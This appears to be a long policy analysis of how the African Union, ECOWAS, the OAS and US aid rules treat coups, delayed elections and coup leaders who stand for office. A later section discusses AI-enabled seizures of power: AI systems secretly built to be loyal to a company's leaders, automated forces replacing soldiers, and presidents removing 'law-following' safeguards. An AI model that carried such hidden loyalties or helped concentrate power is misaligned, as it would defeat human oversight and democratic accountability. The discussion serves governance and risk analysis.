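Coup leaders rarely promise an election within the Lomé Declaration's six-month deadline, as many would if they were writing their promises to satisfy it. Recent juntas in Guinea-Bissau, Mali and Niger asked for between one and three years. Either they were not thinking about the written deadline or, more likely, they knew that the African Union does not insist on it. This suggests that plotters respond more to how the rules are applied than to what they say, which a study of the texts alone would miss.

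If American aid were an important reason for juntas to promise elections, they should have had less reason to do so after the United States cut foreign aid sharply in 2025. Yet Madagascar's new ruler spoke in October 2025 of elections within about two years, and Guinea-Bissau's officers promised elections a month later. These two cases are weak evidence against the idea that US aid drives such promises, especially since the AU could still suspend both countries.

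The US restriction, unlike the AU's practice, applies only when a coup removes an elected leader, and a larger study could use this difference to test whether the US rule encourages promises. If it does, promises should be more common after coups against elected leaders than after other coups, and the gap should be widest in African countries that receive a lot of the aid the rule covers. A similar gap in countries that receive almost none of this aid would suggest that citizens are the more important audience. The study would have to record every public promise and its date, including promises made weeks after the takeover. There may be too few coups since 1990 to give a clear answer.

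## What happens when the promised election falls due

When the promised election falls due, some coup leaders hold it, stand in it and win, while others postpone it. The African Union bars coup leaders from standing in these elections but has no set penalty for postponing them. In recent years it has mostly tolerated both.

### Coup leaders who stood and won

Five African coups since 2008 have ended with the coup leader as elected president and the country in good standing at the AU.

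| Coup | What the new rulers promised | Who stood and won | AU suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mauritania, 2008 | An early presidential election, first set for June 2009 | General Mohamed Ould Abdel Aziz, July 2009, about 53% | August 2008 to summer 2009 |
| Egypt, 2013 | An early presidential election, with a civilian as interim president | General Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, May 2014, about 97% | July 2013 to June 2014 |
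| Chad, 2021 | An election within 18 months | General Mahamat Idriss Déby, May 2024, 61% | None |
| Gabon, 2023 | An election in August 2025 | General Brice Oligui Nguema, April 2025, more than 90% | August 2023 to April 2025 |
| Guinea, 2021 | An election without junta candidates, later due by the end of 2024 | General Mamady Doumbouya, December 2025, about 87% | September 2021 to January 2026 |

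In Mauritania, Aziz had deposed an elected president. The AU suspended the country and in February 2009 added travel bans and asset freezes for members of the junta. Omorogbe, in *A club of incumbents?*, finds that after this coup and five others between 2005 and 2010, the AU would not recognise the new government even when it had support at home. But Aziz then resigned as head of state to run for president. When his opponents threatened a boycott, Senegal and other mediators, including the AU, arranged a deal that delayed the vote by six weeks, created a unity government and left Aziz free to stand. The AU broke no treaty by accepting his victory, because the African Charter, which contains the eligibility bar, had not yet taken effect.

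African leaders closed this route on 2 February 2010 by adopting the ban on standing. In the African Union's *Decision on the Prevention of Unconstitutional Changes of Government* (2010), they also told members not to recognise governments installed by a coup, asked the United Nations to refuse such governments accreditation, and called for zero tolerance of violations of democratic standards that could lead to a coup. Niger was then a member in good standing, although its president, Mamadou Tandja, had extended his mandate through a disputed referendum the year before. Soldiers overthrew him sixteen days after the decision.

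The ban held for four years. Guinea in 2010, Niger in 2011, Madagascar and Mali in 2013 and Guinea-Bissau in early 2014 all held presidential elections after coups, and none of the coup leaders stood. The AU's decision may not have been the main reason. All five countries depended on donors, who also wanted the soldiers to leave, and coup leaders had often stepped aside before 2010 too. Powell and Ben Hammou count eleven African coups between 2003 and 2012 and find that the people behind them kept power through an election in only two, Togo in 2005 and Mauritania in 2008. They evidently do not count François Bozizé, who led a rebel force to seize power in the Central African Republic.

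This run ended with Egypt. Egypt had not signed the Charter, but the 2010 decision applied to every AU member. The AU suspended Egypt two days after the coup, then sent observers to an election in which Sisi was the overwhelming favourite, and readmitted the country less than three weeks after voting ended. Egypt was one of the largest contributors to the AU's budget, so a long exclusion was expensive for the AU as well.

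In 2021 the African Union (AU) asked Chad's military council to accept a civilian-led transition of 18 months, confine itself to defence and bar its own members from standing for election, according to Zulueta-Fülscher and Noël's *The 2021 Coup Pandemic*. The council left these conditions out of its transitional charter, which also allowed the 18 months to be renewed once. In October 2022 a national dialogue extended the transition by two years and left the council's leader, Mahamat Déby, free to run. *Cementing Junta Rule* (2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that the AU's Peace and Security Council did not put Chad on its agenda in the year before the vote.

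The chairperson of the AU Commission then withheld the usual congratulations and later explained that offering them would have violated the Council's decisions, according to *Can AU's anti-coup norm survive* (2025) by Solomon Dersso, who directs Amani Africa, a research organisation that follows the AU. Dersso reports that the Council itself listed Chad among the countries that had "successfully" held elections that year, congratulated it and invited it to address a session.

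The Council did less in Gabon. Its members visited the country before the election, and civil society representatives warned them that the vote would entrench Nguema. Dersso found no sign in the mission's report or the Council's communiqué about it that the members had raised the ban with Gabon's rulers. Nguema held the vote four months ahead of his own timetable. The AU lifted the suspension eighteen days later, and the United States ended its aid restriction.

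Guinea fits the pattern, although Doumbouya took longer. His junta's transitional charter barred junta members from standing for election. In 2022 he agreed with ECOWAS to end the transition in December 2024, but he missed that date. The 2025 referendum replaced the charter with a constitution that let him run. CSIS had anticipated this before the vote because Chad's rulers had followed the same sequence of a national dialogue, a referendum and an election with a predictable winner. In Niger, a 2025 national dialogue recommended five more years of transition, after which the coup leaders could stand.

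Guinea's suspension lasted more than four years and Egypt's less than one, mainly because Doumbouya took longer to hold an election. The AU readmitted Egypt, Gabon and Guinea within four weeks of their elections. Six African coups since 2013 have led to a presidential election, counting Burkina Faso's in 2014 and Zimbabwe's in 2017 along with those in Egypt, Chad, Gabon and Guinea. The coup leader or a close associate won every one of these elections except Burkina Faso's. Several other juntas from this period have not held a presidential election.

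### Promises that slip

Guinea-Bissau's army took power three days after the November 2025 general election, before the official results were released. President Embaló and the opposition candidate Fernando Dias had both claimed victory. According to Amani Africa, Embaló arranged the coup himself to prevent his defeat. The new rulers promised a one-year transition and scheduled presidential and legislative elections for 6 December 2026.

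In October 2026 the prime minister said conditions were not in place for a December vote, but gave no other date. On 26 November the transitional president, General Horta Inta-a, moved both elections to 26 November 2028. According to ABC News, he gave technical, material and financial reasons in his decree and argued that a badly prepared election would damage public confidence.

Two days later, ECOWAS expressed "deep concern" about the extension, which it called a unilateral decision according to Amoussou's *Guinée-Bissau : la CEDEAO demande de revoir la transition prolongée* (2026). It asked the junta to reconsider and to negotiate a realistic timetable with Senegal, its chosen mediator. It also took note of the junta's reasons and offered to help with the difficulties so that the transition could be shorter, according to Xinhua's *ECOWAS urges Guinea-Bissau to reconsider political transition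 extension* (2026).

The AU Commission's chairperson, Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, followed on 30 November. According to Xinhua's *AU urges Guinea-Bissau to reconsider elections extension* (2026), he asked for a new electoral timetable "with clear and verifiable milestones", the release of political prisoners held without trial and an end to bans on peaceful political activity. Agence Afrique's *L'UA exhorte les autorités de transition bissau-guinéennes à reconsidérer le report* (2026) traces some of these requests to a Peace and Security Council meeting on 1 October, eight weeks before the postponement.

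Neither organisation is reported to have added a penalty or set a deadline. Guinea-Bissau remains suspended from both, but the suspensions began before it missed the election date. For the junta, postponement therefore means two more years of a penalty it has already adapted to.

ECOWAS' offer also gives Inta-a something to bargain with. Mali's junta won relief from sanctions in 2022 by shortening an even longer extension. Guinea-Bissau's rulers have announced elections for 2028, so they could agree to 2027 and appear to concede something, though they would still be a year late.

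Madagascar's rulers have not missed an election date, but they have become vaguer about when they will hold elections. In February 2026 they gave the Southern African Development Community (SADC) a programme that scheduled a first vote, probably a constitutional referendum, for between May and July 2027 and a presidential election by the end of that year. The programme allowed for changes if national affairs required them.

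Colonel Michael Randrianirina then put a council of Christian churches in charge of the national consultations. The churches published a new calendar that did not mention elections. L'Express de Madagascar's *Calendrier de la refondation* (2026) reports that SADC's leaders held a special summit by video on 29 June and urged the government to keep to a precise, public timetable leading to an elected government. The newspaper thought the omission might have disappointed SADC, though the churches may have considered election dates outside their mandate.

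On 16 August Randrianirina met South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, in Durban. The Malagasy presidency announced on its Facebook page that Randrianirina had confirmed July 2027 for the first election, in line with the existing calendar. Two days later he told reporters that nobody had given such a date. According to L'Express de Madagascar's *Le chef de l'État apporte des précisions* (2026), he had said that the electoral commission would be ready to organise a vote from July and that elections would take place in 2027.

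The presidency had published the date in Malagasy, so a mistake by its press office is as good an explanation for the correction as an attempt to tell foreigners one thing and citizens another. The correction still matters because nobody can hold Randrianirina to a month he has disowned. SADC also has little to threaten him with, since it never suspended Madagascar.

### Whether leniency invites more coups

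Dersso argues that the AU's leniency creates moral hazard by making coups more attractive. Suspension only delays the recognition that coup leaders want, whereas the ban on their standing in elections was supposed to deny it altogether.

In Amani Africa's account, by Dersso and Biruk Shewadeg, officers learned from Chad that the AU might overlook a takeover if an election followed, and from Gabon that even a suspended general could win recognition fairly quickly. Officers in other countries would then see the bar as negotiable.

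The logic is sound, but most of the coups since 2020 came before the elections in Chad and Gabon. The later coups fit the argument only partly, since Guinea-Bissau's officers had seen Gabon's example and still chose to delay rather than hold a quick election. Perhaps they saw that the AU tolerated delay as well. Nguema could also expect to win comfortably because he had removed a family that had ruled for more than five decades. A less popular general would have good reason to postpone the vote.

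Dersso does not think African governments have deliberately abandoned the bar, since doing so would encourage their own armies to stage coups. Dersso therefore sees the recent cases as an aberration rather than a new rule of customary law. In this account, governments have become lenient partly because long suspensions make it harder to cooperate on other regional problems, and partly because their failure to act on term limits has weakened their authority to punish soldiers.

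That is probably right about the law, but the appeal to self-interest is weaker than Dersso suggests. A government that readmits a neighbour immediately gains a partner for trade or border security, while the added risk of coups is spread across the continent and may not materialise for years. Each government can therefore have a reason to be lenient even if all would be safer with a firm rule. Presidents who came to power through a coup have even less reason to insist on the bar.

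Thyne and Hitch compared how foreign states and international organisations reacted to coups with how democratic the new regimes became, and concluded that outsiders play a key role. They argue that support encourages juntas to hold elections, while condemnation makes them more authoritarian. If so, the firmness Dersso wants could make the present junta more authoritarian while deterring the next one.

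The correlation is hard to interpret because outsiders choose whom to condemn. Diplomats are likely to be friendlier to officers who seem sincere about leaving and harsher to those who have jailed opponents. Democratic support would then be correlated with better outcomes even if it did not cause them. The level of democracy is also a broader measure than whether the junta held its election. Chad held one, but CSIS cites a human rights report of growing harassment of activists under the military regime before and after the vote.

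Chad also shows that Thyne and Hitch's mechanism works only if support is conditional. France accepted the military council in April 2021, citing exceptional circumstances, and later called for a civilian unity government and elections within 18 months. The council fulfilled neither request, and France remained its ally. A leader who expects foreign support either way doesn't need to hold an election to keep it. Chad, not France, eventually ended their defence agreement, in November 2024.

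Oisín Tansey's 2016 article *The Limits of the "Democratic Coup" Thesis* is more pessimistic about outsiders. Tansey argues that coups since the Cold War have usually led to authoritarian rule, and that foreign governments help sustain it by declining to punish the new rulers or by actively supporting them. Egypt fits this well, since Gulf money replaced any aid the United States might have withheld. Tansey's argument also limits what Thyne and Hitch's finding implies for policy. Democracies may offer support in return for elections, but a junta with another patron can refuse, and the democracies themselves sometimes want a military ally more than an election.

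Outsiders may matter less than these arguments assume. Research described in The Conversation's *Military coups in Africa* covered 32 cases and found that juntas gave up executive power in half of them, though many of those came close to ending in military rule. The researchers looked first at domestic conditions, such as how united the army was and what civil society and political parties could do. Dahl and Gleditsch likewise emphasise popular mobilisation, which helped defeat Burkina Faso's presidential guard in 2015.

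### Enforcing the eligibility bar

Amani Africa wants the Peace and Security Council to publicly reaffirm the bar on coup leaders standing for election, even though the Council failed to enforce it in Chad and Gabon. CSIS goes further, proposing that the AU keep a country suspended whenever a coup leader becomes president. This would be the simplest reform to apply, because anyone can check whether a coup leader is on the ballot.

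If the AU objects only after the coup leader has won, it has to reject a result that citizens may have welcomed. It could instead state the bar on coup leaders running in its first decision after a coup, repeat it when the junta drafts its transitional charter, and warn before candidates register that the suspension will continue if the coup leader wins. In Gabon, the Council's visit before the election was an obvious opportunity to do this.

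Foreign enforcers cannot rely on a country's own charter to keep interim leaders from running, because the junta can replace it. Mali's 2020 charter barred the interim president, vice-president and ministers from standing in the first elections, as ECOWAS had demanded. Goïta, then vice-president, still seized the presidency in 2021, and in 2025 the appointed legislature gave him a renewable five-year term without an election. In Guinea, voters approved a constitution that removed a similar ban.

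Under CSIS' proposal, a country's exclusion from the AU would end only when its leader leaves office. Sisi is still president, so Egypt would have been excluded for more than a decade. A general facing exclusion for that long might decide not to hold an election at all. The AU could reduce this risk by offering a junta immediate readmission and help with the transition, but only if its leader leaves office.

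The AU's bar on coup leaders standing for election also cannot be applied when the AU does not find that a coup took place. In 2017, soldiers placed Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe under house arrest. He then resigned, and his former vice-president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, succeeded him. The AU first said that the events seemed like a coup, then welcomed Mugabe's decision to step down. Because it had not found a coup, it had no grounds to exclude Mnangagwa from the 2018 election, which he won.

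Keeping officers off the ballot does not prevent further coups either. Powell and Ben Hammou list four coups whose leaders did not contest the election that followed: Mauritania in 2005, Egypt in 2011, Mali in 2012 and Burkina Faso in 2014. Soldiers later overthrew the winner in all four countries. This suggests that the original coup leaders were only part of the problem, and it is a reason to combine the bar on their candidacy with help for the new civilian government.

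### Automatic penalties for missed dates

With an automatic penalty, outsiders would agree in advance on what happens if an election date passes without a vote. The junta could no longer reopen the whole negotiation by announcing a delay, and foreign governments would not need to find the political will to act each time.

Mali is the nearest precedent, and ECOWAS did not punish its election delays automatically. When Mali's rulers indicated in 2021 that the vote due the following February would be postponed, ECOWAS sanctioned members of the government, the appointed legislature and their families, but not Goïta or the foreign minister. It imposed economic sanctions only in January 2022, and did not restore them when Mali missed its next election date, in February 2024. By then Mali had announced it was leaving the bloc.

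CSIS concludes that timid enforcement does not satisfy juntas, because Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left ECOWAS after it had reopened borders and lifted sanctions. But Niger announced its departure while it was still under sanctions, so its case could equally suggest that harsh penalties drive members out. An organization that promises automatic penalties must be willing to lose a member over them.

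Penalties for missed dates would also discourage juntas from naming any. Most would become as reluctant to commit to a date as Randrianirina is to commit to July 2027, and others would choose one so distant that they could hardly miss it. Outsiders would need a default deadline for juntas that set none. The Lomé Declaration's six-month period could serve as that deadline if the AU enforced it.

A junta can also have a genuine reason for delay, as Guinea-Bissau's may. A rule that allowed no delay could force an election without a proper voter register, which would make it easier to rig. Outsiders can test the junta's reason by offering the money and equipment it says it lacks. If the junta refuses them, or accepts them and still postpones the vote, the case for a penalty becomes much stronger. ECOWAS has offered to help Guinea-Bissau but has not said what it would do if the vote were still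 delayed.

Interim deadlines, like the verifiable milestones Youssouf requested, would reveal problems earlier. In Madagascar, the electoral commission began updating the voter register in July 2026 and expects to finish between April and June 2027. Outsiders could impose modest penalties if that work runs late, instead of waiting until the end of 2027 to learn whether the presidential election will take place.

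Penalties could target individuals instead of the whole country. CSIS recommends that the United States coordinate with the AU and regional bodies to impose economic and travel sanctions on people who obstruct a transition. These would spare traders and patients the effects of a border closure. But the AU's individual sanctions on Mauritania's junta in 2009 did not stop Aziz from standing for election, and officers who never travel or bank abroad have little to fear from them.

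### Judging the election

Outsiders could also make readmission depend on how free the election was. The Peace and Security Council intended this for Gabon, where it asked for free, fair and credible elections under AU observation. But it is hard to know what to observe, because voters may queue peacefully and officials may count honestly on polling day even though the junta has appointed the judges, written the electoral law and kept its strongest opponents off the ballot.

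A huge majority does not prove fraud, since Nguema might also have won a fair contest. A better assessment would start months before the vote and cover whether serious opponents could register, campaign and appeal to a court that the junta had not chosen. It would also require independent observers, whose numbers are shrinking. In 2024 Chad's junta refused observers funded by the European Union. For Gabon's election, the European Union cancelled its mission, and the United States funded no observers after reviewing its foreign aid.

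Foreign governments can judge the election carefully and still overlook the army's power. After Mugabe's fall, they asked Zimbabwe's new rulers for a reasonably credible vote in 2018 as a step towards renewed economic aid. Brookings' *Understanding the evolution and state of democracy in Zimbabwe* argues that focusing on the election led them to neglect reform of the army, which had carried out the coup and upheld the authoritarian system. Readmitting a government that rigged its post-coup election rewards the rigging as well as the coup, and Sebastian Elischer, quoted in ADF, warns that juntas which rig these elections become entrenched for the medium and long term.

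The AU would find this standard difficult to apply because many of its members share the practices they would be judging. If the Council refused to readmit Gabon because the president had shaped the courts and the electoral rules in his favour, it would have to explain why it seats presidents who did the same without a coup. Amani Africa accepts that consequence and also calls for firmer action against rigged elections and altered term limits. The eligibility bar is easier for the AU's members to enforce, since most of them can do so without condemning themselves.

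## Whether the existing rules would cover a seizure of power with AI

Governments wrote the anti-coup rules mainly with soldiers in mind. An officer who wants the presidency has to win over other commanders, and then troops and civil servants have to obey. Some researchers expect advanced AI to make much of this cooperation unnecessary, because a small group could use it to do work that once required many soldiers and officials. The rules would cover such a takeover if officers staged it openly against an elected president, but they fit much less well if the person seizing power is already president or runs a technology company.

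### Why a plotter might need fewer people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, makes the general argument that people who want to seize power have always needed helpers, who can refuse. Pedro Castillo lost Peru's presidency within hours in 2022 because the army would not support him. If machines did the army's work and obeyed one person, far fewer people could refuse.

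Davidson and colleagues describe three ways someone could use AI to seize power, and they think such a coup could happen even in an established democracy. A head of government or a commander could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to that person. Someone at an AI company could secretly build this kind of loyalty into systems that a government later adopts. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to gain power over everyone else.

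The need for soldiers also restrains governments between coups. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a government cannot antagonise its security forces too much, or badly harm the people they come from, because those forces could overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Automated forces would weaken this restraint, and AI surveillance could also make protest less effective.

AI could raise a plotter's chances of both seizing power and keeping it. Penalties may also deter coups by making potential recruits hesitate, as in the model by Baker and colleagues, but this hesitation matters less to a plotter who needs few recruits.

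Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, doubts that AI can free rulers from depending on other people. AI systems need engineers to maintain and retrain them, and a ruler cannot easily check the engineers' work. Automation would therefore replace a large group of unreliable subordinates with a smaller one that is harder to supervise. Officials can also resist these systems. In China, an anti-corruption system flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism, and local governments began rolling it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored.

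This objection holds only as long as AI systems need people to maintain them, and Gunitsky expects they will for the foreseeable future. Davidson and colleagues are mainly concerned with later systems that could do the engineers' work too. Even on Gunitsky's view, a takeover might need dozens of people instead of the thousands it once needed.

### Four cases

The table applies the four triggers to four possible takeovers. Each entry assumes that the rule applies to the country concerned and that voters freely elected its government.

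| Case | African Union | ECOWAS | Inter-American Democratic Charter | US aid restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers use autonomous forces to remove the president | Covered: a coup against an elected government | Covered: an abrupt end to democracy "by any means" | Covered: an interruption, and an overthrow by force | Covered: the military deposes an elected leader |
| An elected leader uses AI to escape legal limits | Partly covered: the leader must change the law to block a democratic change of government, or refuse to leave after losing | Doubtful: the change may not be abrupt | Partly covered: an "alteration", for which suspension is legally doubtful | Not covered: nobody has deposed the leader |
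| Company leaders gain control of the state through its AI systems | Probably covered if they openly replace the government, doubtful if it stays in office as a front | Covered if the change is sudden and visible | Probably an interruption if the government falls, but suspension may require "force" | Probably not covered: the military may have played no part |
| Officers in a small state use imported AI | Covered: the origin of the technology is irrelevant | Covered for the same reason | Covered for the same reason | Covered if the officers direct the systems, less clear if foreign contractors do |

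In many countries the wording would not matter, because three of the rules are regional and the fourth affects only recipients of American aid. None of the four would apply to a takeover in China, for example.

The existing rules would most easily cover a coup by officers who command autonomous forces, because none of the rules depends on how many people took part or whether a human fired the weapons. Section 7008 requires the military to play a decisive role, and a dozen officers could do that with machines as surely as with battalions.

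Importing the AI changes little about how the rules apply as long as local officers give the orders. But Gunitsky points out that most autocracies will have to rent advanced AI from abroad, so foreigners may operate some of it. African governments' clause on mercenaries might then fit better than their clause on coups. The African Union's (AU) power to penalise those who support a coup elsewhere covers only its member states, so it could not be used against a foreign supplier.

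The rules are harder to apply to company leaders. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) expects every country's military eventually to depend wholly on AI for protection against other countries' AI-run militaries. The leading AI companies are now within a few months of one another, but one that pulled far ahead could gain unprecedented power. If its leaders used the military's AI systems to remove a president without any officer taking part, US officials would have to decide whether "the military" had played a decisive role. If the company instead disabled the government's systems without anyone firing a shot, OAS members would have to decide whether that counted as force. ECOWAS has the most useful wording here, since "by any means" covers new kinds of perpetrators as well as new kinds of weapons.

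### Leaders who are already in office

An elected leader could gain a great deal of power from AI without breaking any law. Rozenshtein (2025) argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that human limitations constrained earlier expansions of US presidential power and that AI removes them. Rozenshtein's example, quoted in Lawfare, is that one person cannot supervise 400 agencies. AI could do this for a president by monitoring agencies and inserting the president's preferences into countless administrative decisions, according to an abstract for the Law and Technology Workshop.

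*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) predicts that AI will eventually reach the US federal workforce, under this administration or another. Other governments have announced faster plans. According to Gunitsky, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates said in 2026 that AI agents would take over more than half of federal government operations within two years. No anti-coup rule treats this kind of automation as a violation, and it would be odd if one did, because governments also automate offices to save money.

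If the leader does break the law, the African and American charters can apply, but they have gaps. The African Charter's fifth category covers only changes to the constitution or the law. A president who changes neither but has automated agencies ignore court rulings would fall outside it. The AU would have to add a category for this and persuade its members to use it against one of their own.

Regional organisations have occasionally acted against incumbents. Mwita Chacha recounts two cases in the essay collection *Forum: A Coup at the Capitol?* (Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues 2022). In 2010 President Laurent Gbagbo of Côte d'Ivoire refused to accept an election defeat, and the AU suspended the country until the winner could take office. AU mediation failed, and Gbagbo left power only when his rival's forces arrested him with the help of UN peacekeepers and French troops. When Yahya Jammeh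 of The Gambia rejected his defeat in 2016, the AU announced that it would stop recognising him as president. He left in January 2017, with ECOWAS troops ready to remove him.

In both cases the electoral authorities had declared someone else the winner, so other governments had a clear result to defend. A leader who used AI to weaken the opposition before polling day might never lose an election. If no defeat was announced, other governments might find it as hard to act as the OAS did over Venezuela.

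This gap matters because incumbents may be the people most likely to seize power with AI. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026), estimates a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. The estimate combines gut feeling with a simple model, so the exact number deserves little weight, but the ranking of the routes is informative. Most of the risk involves a head of government. Routes led by company leaders add up to only about 8 per cent, mainly because a company's government can see it becoming too powerful and stop it.

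The two largest routes on nonplus's list are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader joining forces with a leading AI company. The first does not require overthrowing any government. In the second, the elected leader stays in office, so US officials would have no deposed president to cite.

### How experts disagreed about the US Capitol

On 6 January 2021 a crowd of Donald Trump's supporters broke into the US Capitol to stop Congress from certifying his election defeat. Cameras recorded much of the attack, but the contributors to the forum still disagreed about whether it was an attempted coup.

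Jonathan Powell and Salah Ben Hammou think the word "coup" fits badly because scholars use it for attempts against the person in power, and Trump was still president. They suggest "self-coup" may fit better. But one definition in their table, the Cline Center's, also covers efforts to displace the highest authority in any branch of government, which could include Congress.

Drew Kinney calls the attack a civilian-led coup attempt. Kinney argues that a coup differs from an insurrection because it aims to take executive authority, and that the participants do not have to be soldiers or officials. Kinney cites a July 1963 attempt in Syria in which most participants were civilians. But Erica De Bruin warns against stretching the term, because what scholars know about preventing coups comes from cases in which military officers decided the outcome. The same advice may not work against other attacks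 on democracy.

Amy Erica Smith and Lucas Borba doubt that anyone can settle the argument, because people call something a coup partly to express outrage. They would instead ask whether an action removes a leader or keeps one in power, and how openly it violates the constitution. By those criteria, the attack falls in the same category as President Fujimori's closure of Peru's Congress in 1992, since both were overtly unconstitutional attempts to keep a leader in office.

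Experts would also disagree about whether an AI-enabled takeover was a coup, because the definitions that Powell and colleagues collect differ. William Thompson's, from 1973, requires the plotters to be members of the regular armed forces, so a company's engineers could not stage a coup. Christian Bjørnskov and Martin Rode count only attempts to take power in less than seven days. Edward Luttwak's definition from 1968 fits an AI-enabled takeover surprisingly well. In his definition, plotters infiltrate "a small but critical segment of the state apparatus" and use it to displace the government from control of the rest. An AI system that runs a ministry or directs an army could be such a segment.

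The label can also affect how citizens respond. De Bruin cites survey experiments in Egypt, Tunisia and Algeria, where people were significantly less supportive of the military removing a president when the researchers called it a coup. If experts cannot agree on whether to call an AI-enabled takeover a coup, it may carry less stigma.

### Takeovers that nobody sees

Outsiders applying an anti-coup rule usually look for a date, a government that has lost power and someone responsible. A gradual takeover might lack all three. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) distinguishes deliberate AI-enabled coups from unintentional seizures of power, in which governments come to depend on advanced AI for critical strategic operations. The company that controls the AI could gain power over the state this way without anyone plotting it, and there would then be no coup leader for the AU to bar from standing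 for election.

Rose Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that AI could concentrate power in very few hands without a coup or a dramatic end to democracy. In one scenario she describes, elections continue and candidates win by offering voters the most attractive material benefits, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe. ECOWAS could hardly call this an abrupt end to democracy, and election observers might find nothing wrong with the vote.

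Concealment also makes a seizure of power harder to prove. If an AI company had secretly made a government's systems loyal to the company's leaders, ministers could go on signing decisions while no longer controlling which options they were given or how their decisions were carried out. The proof would probably be in the company's records or in the systems themselves, which foreign ambassadors cannot inspect. The ambassadors would have to rely on an insider, a rival company or the political opposition, and the last two would have reasons to exaggerate.

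A formal resignation has sometimes kept the rules from applying, even when it was obviously made under pressure. In February 2011 the Egyptian army forced President Hosni Mubarak to resign after mass protests. The AU acknowledged the resignation, noted the army's plan to hold elections within six months and imposed no penalty. Popular support for his removal may have influenced that decision, though Chacha notes that the AU penalized Sudan in 2019 and Mali in 2020 despite similar support. If a president resigned because someone else had gained control of the state's AI systems, other governments would have much less evidence of coercion than they had in Egypt.

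Gunitsky describes an even less visible possibility, in which engineers strike a deal with a challenger and then let warnings reach the ruler too late. Outsiders might see only a leader who had misjudged a crisis. But the secret may not last, because engineers can talk, and people who want public obedience or foreign recognition as rulers eventually have to reveal themselves. The rules might then apply, perhaps years after the takeover.

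### Wider triggers and their costs

The simplest change to the US rule would be to remove the requirement that the military play a role, so that aid stopped after any coup against an elected leader. But officials would then have to judge every disputed removal by a legislature, and would face demands to cut aid after each one. Smith and Borba found that Google searches for "coup" surged in Brazil during the 2016 impeachment of President Dilma Rousseff and in Paraguay when Congress removed President Fernando Lugo in 2012. Paraguay's courts ruled Lugo's removal constitutional. The US Congress could avoid most of these disputes by extending the current rule only to takeovers by people who have gained control of the military's weapons or command systems.

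Abuses by incumbents need a different approach, because "undermining democracy with AI" could describe almost any government the speaker dislikes. A list of specific acts, such as closing the legislature, cancelling an election that is due or defying a final court ruling, would be easier to apply. Jimmy Carter's proposal for the OAS took the same approach.

AI could also provide some new tests for a seizure of power. The Law and Technology Workshop abstract mentions "law-following" AI as one response. If a country required its official AI systems to refuse illegal orders and a president removed that safeguard, outsiders would have a specific act to date and condemn. But confirming the removal would require technical inspection, and few governments would let foreigners examine their military AI. A leader could also learn which acts the tests cover and avoid them, much as juntas have learned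 to offer a timetable for elections.

Vague wording would make deterrence less fair and also weaker, because plotters who doubt that penalties will apply have less to fear. Governments may also refuse to adopt a broad rule, as African leaders did at Lomé. Officers who overthrew a president could exploit vague wording by claiming that they had acted to stop an AI-enabled seizure of power and would soon hold elections.

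Separate triggers with separate penalties would reduce these risks. De Bruin's argument that different attacks on democracy need different remedies supports this, and so does the difficulty of deciding when to lift a penalty. An election can remove a general from office, but it does little about a company that still controls the state's AI systems or a president who can use them to win. In those cases, the conditions for lifting the penalty would have to include returning the systems to lawful control, and outsiders would need a way to check that this had happened.

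## Who outside the country could penalise a seizure of power with AI

A rule that covered a seizure of power with AI would still need someone outside the country to enforce it. In a small state, foreign AI suppliers and their governments might be able to enforce it. In the United States or China, where the leading AI developers are, several outsiders could withhold something from the new rulers, but none could be confident of making them give up power.

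### What an enforcer needs

Coup leaders in the 1990s often gave way to foreign pressure because they had nowhere else to get money. The Soviet Union had been a major source of aid to poor countries, and Goemans points out that this aid more or less vanished when the country collapsed. After that, a junta that refused to hold an election risked being unable to pay its troops. An enforcer therefore needs the target to depend on it and other patrons to be unable or unwilling to replace what it withholds. Niger depended on ECOWAS in 2023, but it had other patrons who were able and willing to replace what ECOWAS withheld.

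The enforcer also needs time for a penalty to work. Brewer advises US officials that their leverage is strongest when a democracy first begins to erode, and that a crisis is often easiest to influence immediately after a takeover. Most penalties take much longer to have an effect. In 2022, ECOWAS could wait six months for Mali's junta to offer a new timetable because Mali still needed the region's central bank. A penalty fails if new rulers can end their dependence on the enforcer before the penalty hurts them.

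The countries enforcing penalties also have to agree, or goods and money will flow through whichever country doesn't join, as they did through Guinea in 2022. Brewer suggests penalising governments that back coups abroad, for instance by limiting their access to US markets. This is practical only when the enforcing country is stronger than the one backing the coup.

### The United States and China as targets

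The United States and China meet few of these conditions. Neither depends on aid, and each can veto a UN Security Council resolution like the one that authorised force in Haiti in 1994. The General Assembly could condemn a takeover, but according to Brewer it tends to do so without requiring action. NATO, the alliance of the United States, Canada and much of Europe, has no coup provision in its treaty and did not act during coups in Greece and Turkey.

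The OAS could in theory suspend the United States, its leading funder, but it would need votes from members, many of which rely on American trade, security help or money that migrants send home. The African Union compromised quickly over Egypt, and the OAS would have even more reason to compromise over the United States. China belongs to no regional organisation with an anti-coup rule.

Personal sanctions might hurt the head of an American AI company more than they would hurt a typical coup leader. Brewer notes that these sanctions give outsiders leverage only over people with assets in the international financial system, which coup leaders rarely have. The head of an American AI company probably has investments in many countries. But someone who had just gained control of a superpower could afford to lose those investments, or could threaten the governments that froze them.

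### What sanctions on Russia have achieved

The sanctions on Russia since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022 are the best recent evidence on putting pressure on a large state, in this case one with nuclear weapons and a Security Council veto. Western governments wanted to weaken Russia's war effort, not to bring about an election, so the case shows how much sanctions can harm a large country but not whether they could reverse a takeover.

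Astrov (2026), in *Why is Russia so resilient to sanctions?*, counts more than 27,000 sanctions on Russia. The country's economy shrank by 1.4 per cent in 2022, then grew by about 4 per cent in each of the next two years. Growth probably fell below 1 per cent in 2025, but Astrov attributes the slowdown mainly to high interest rates.

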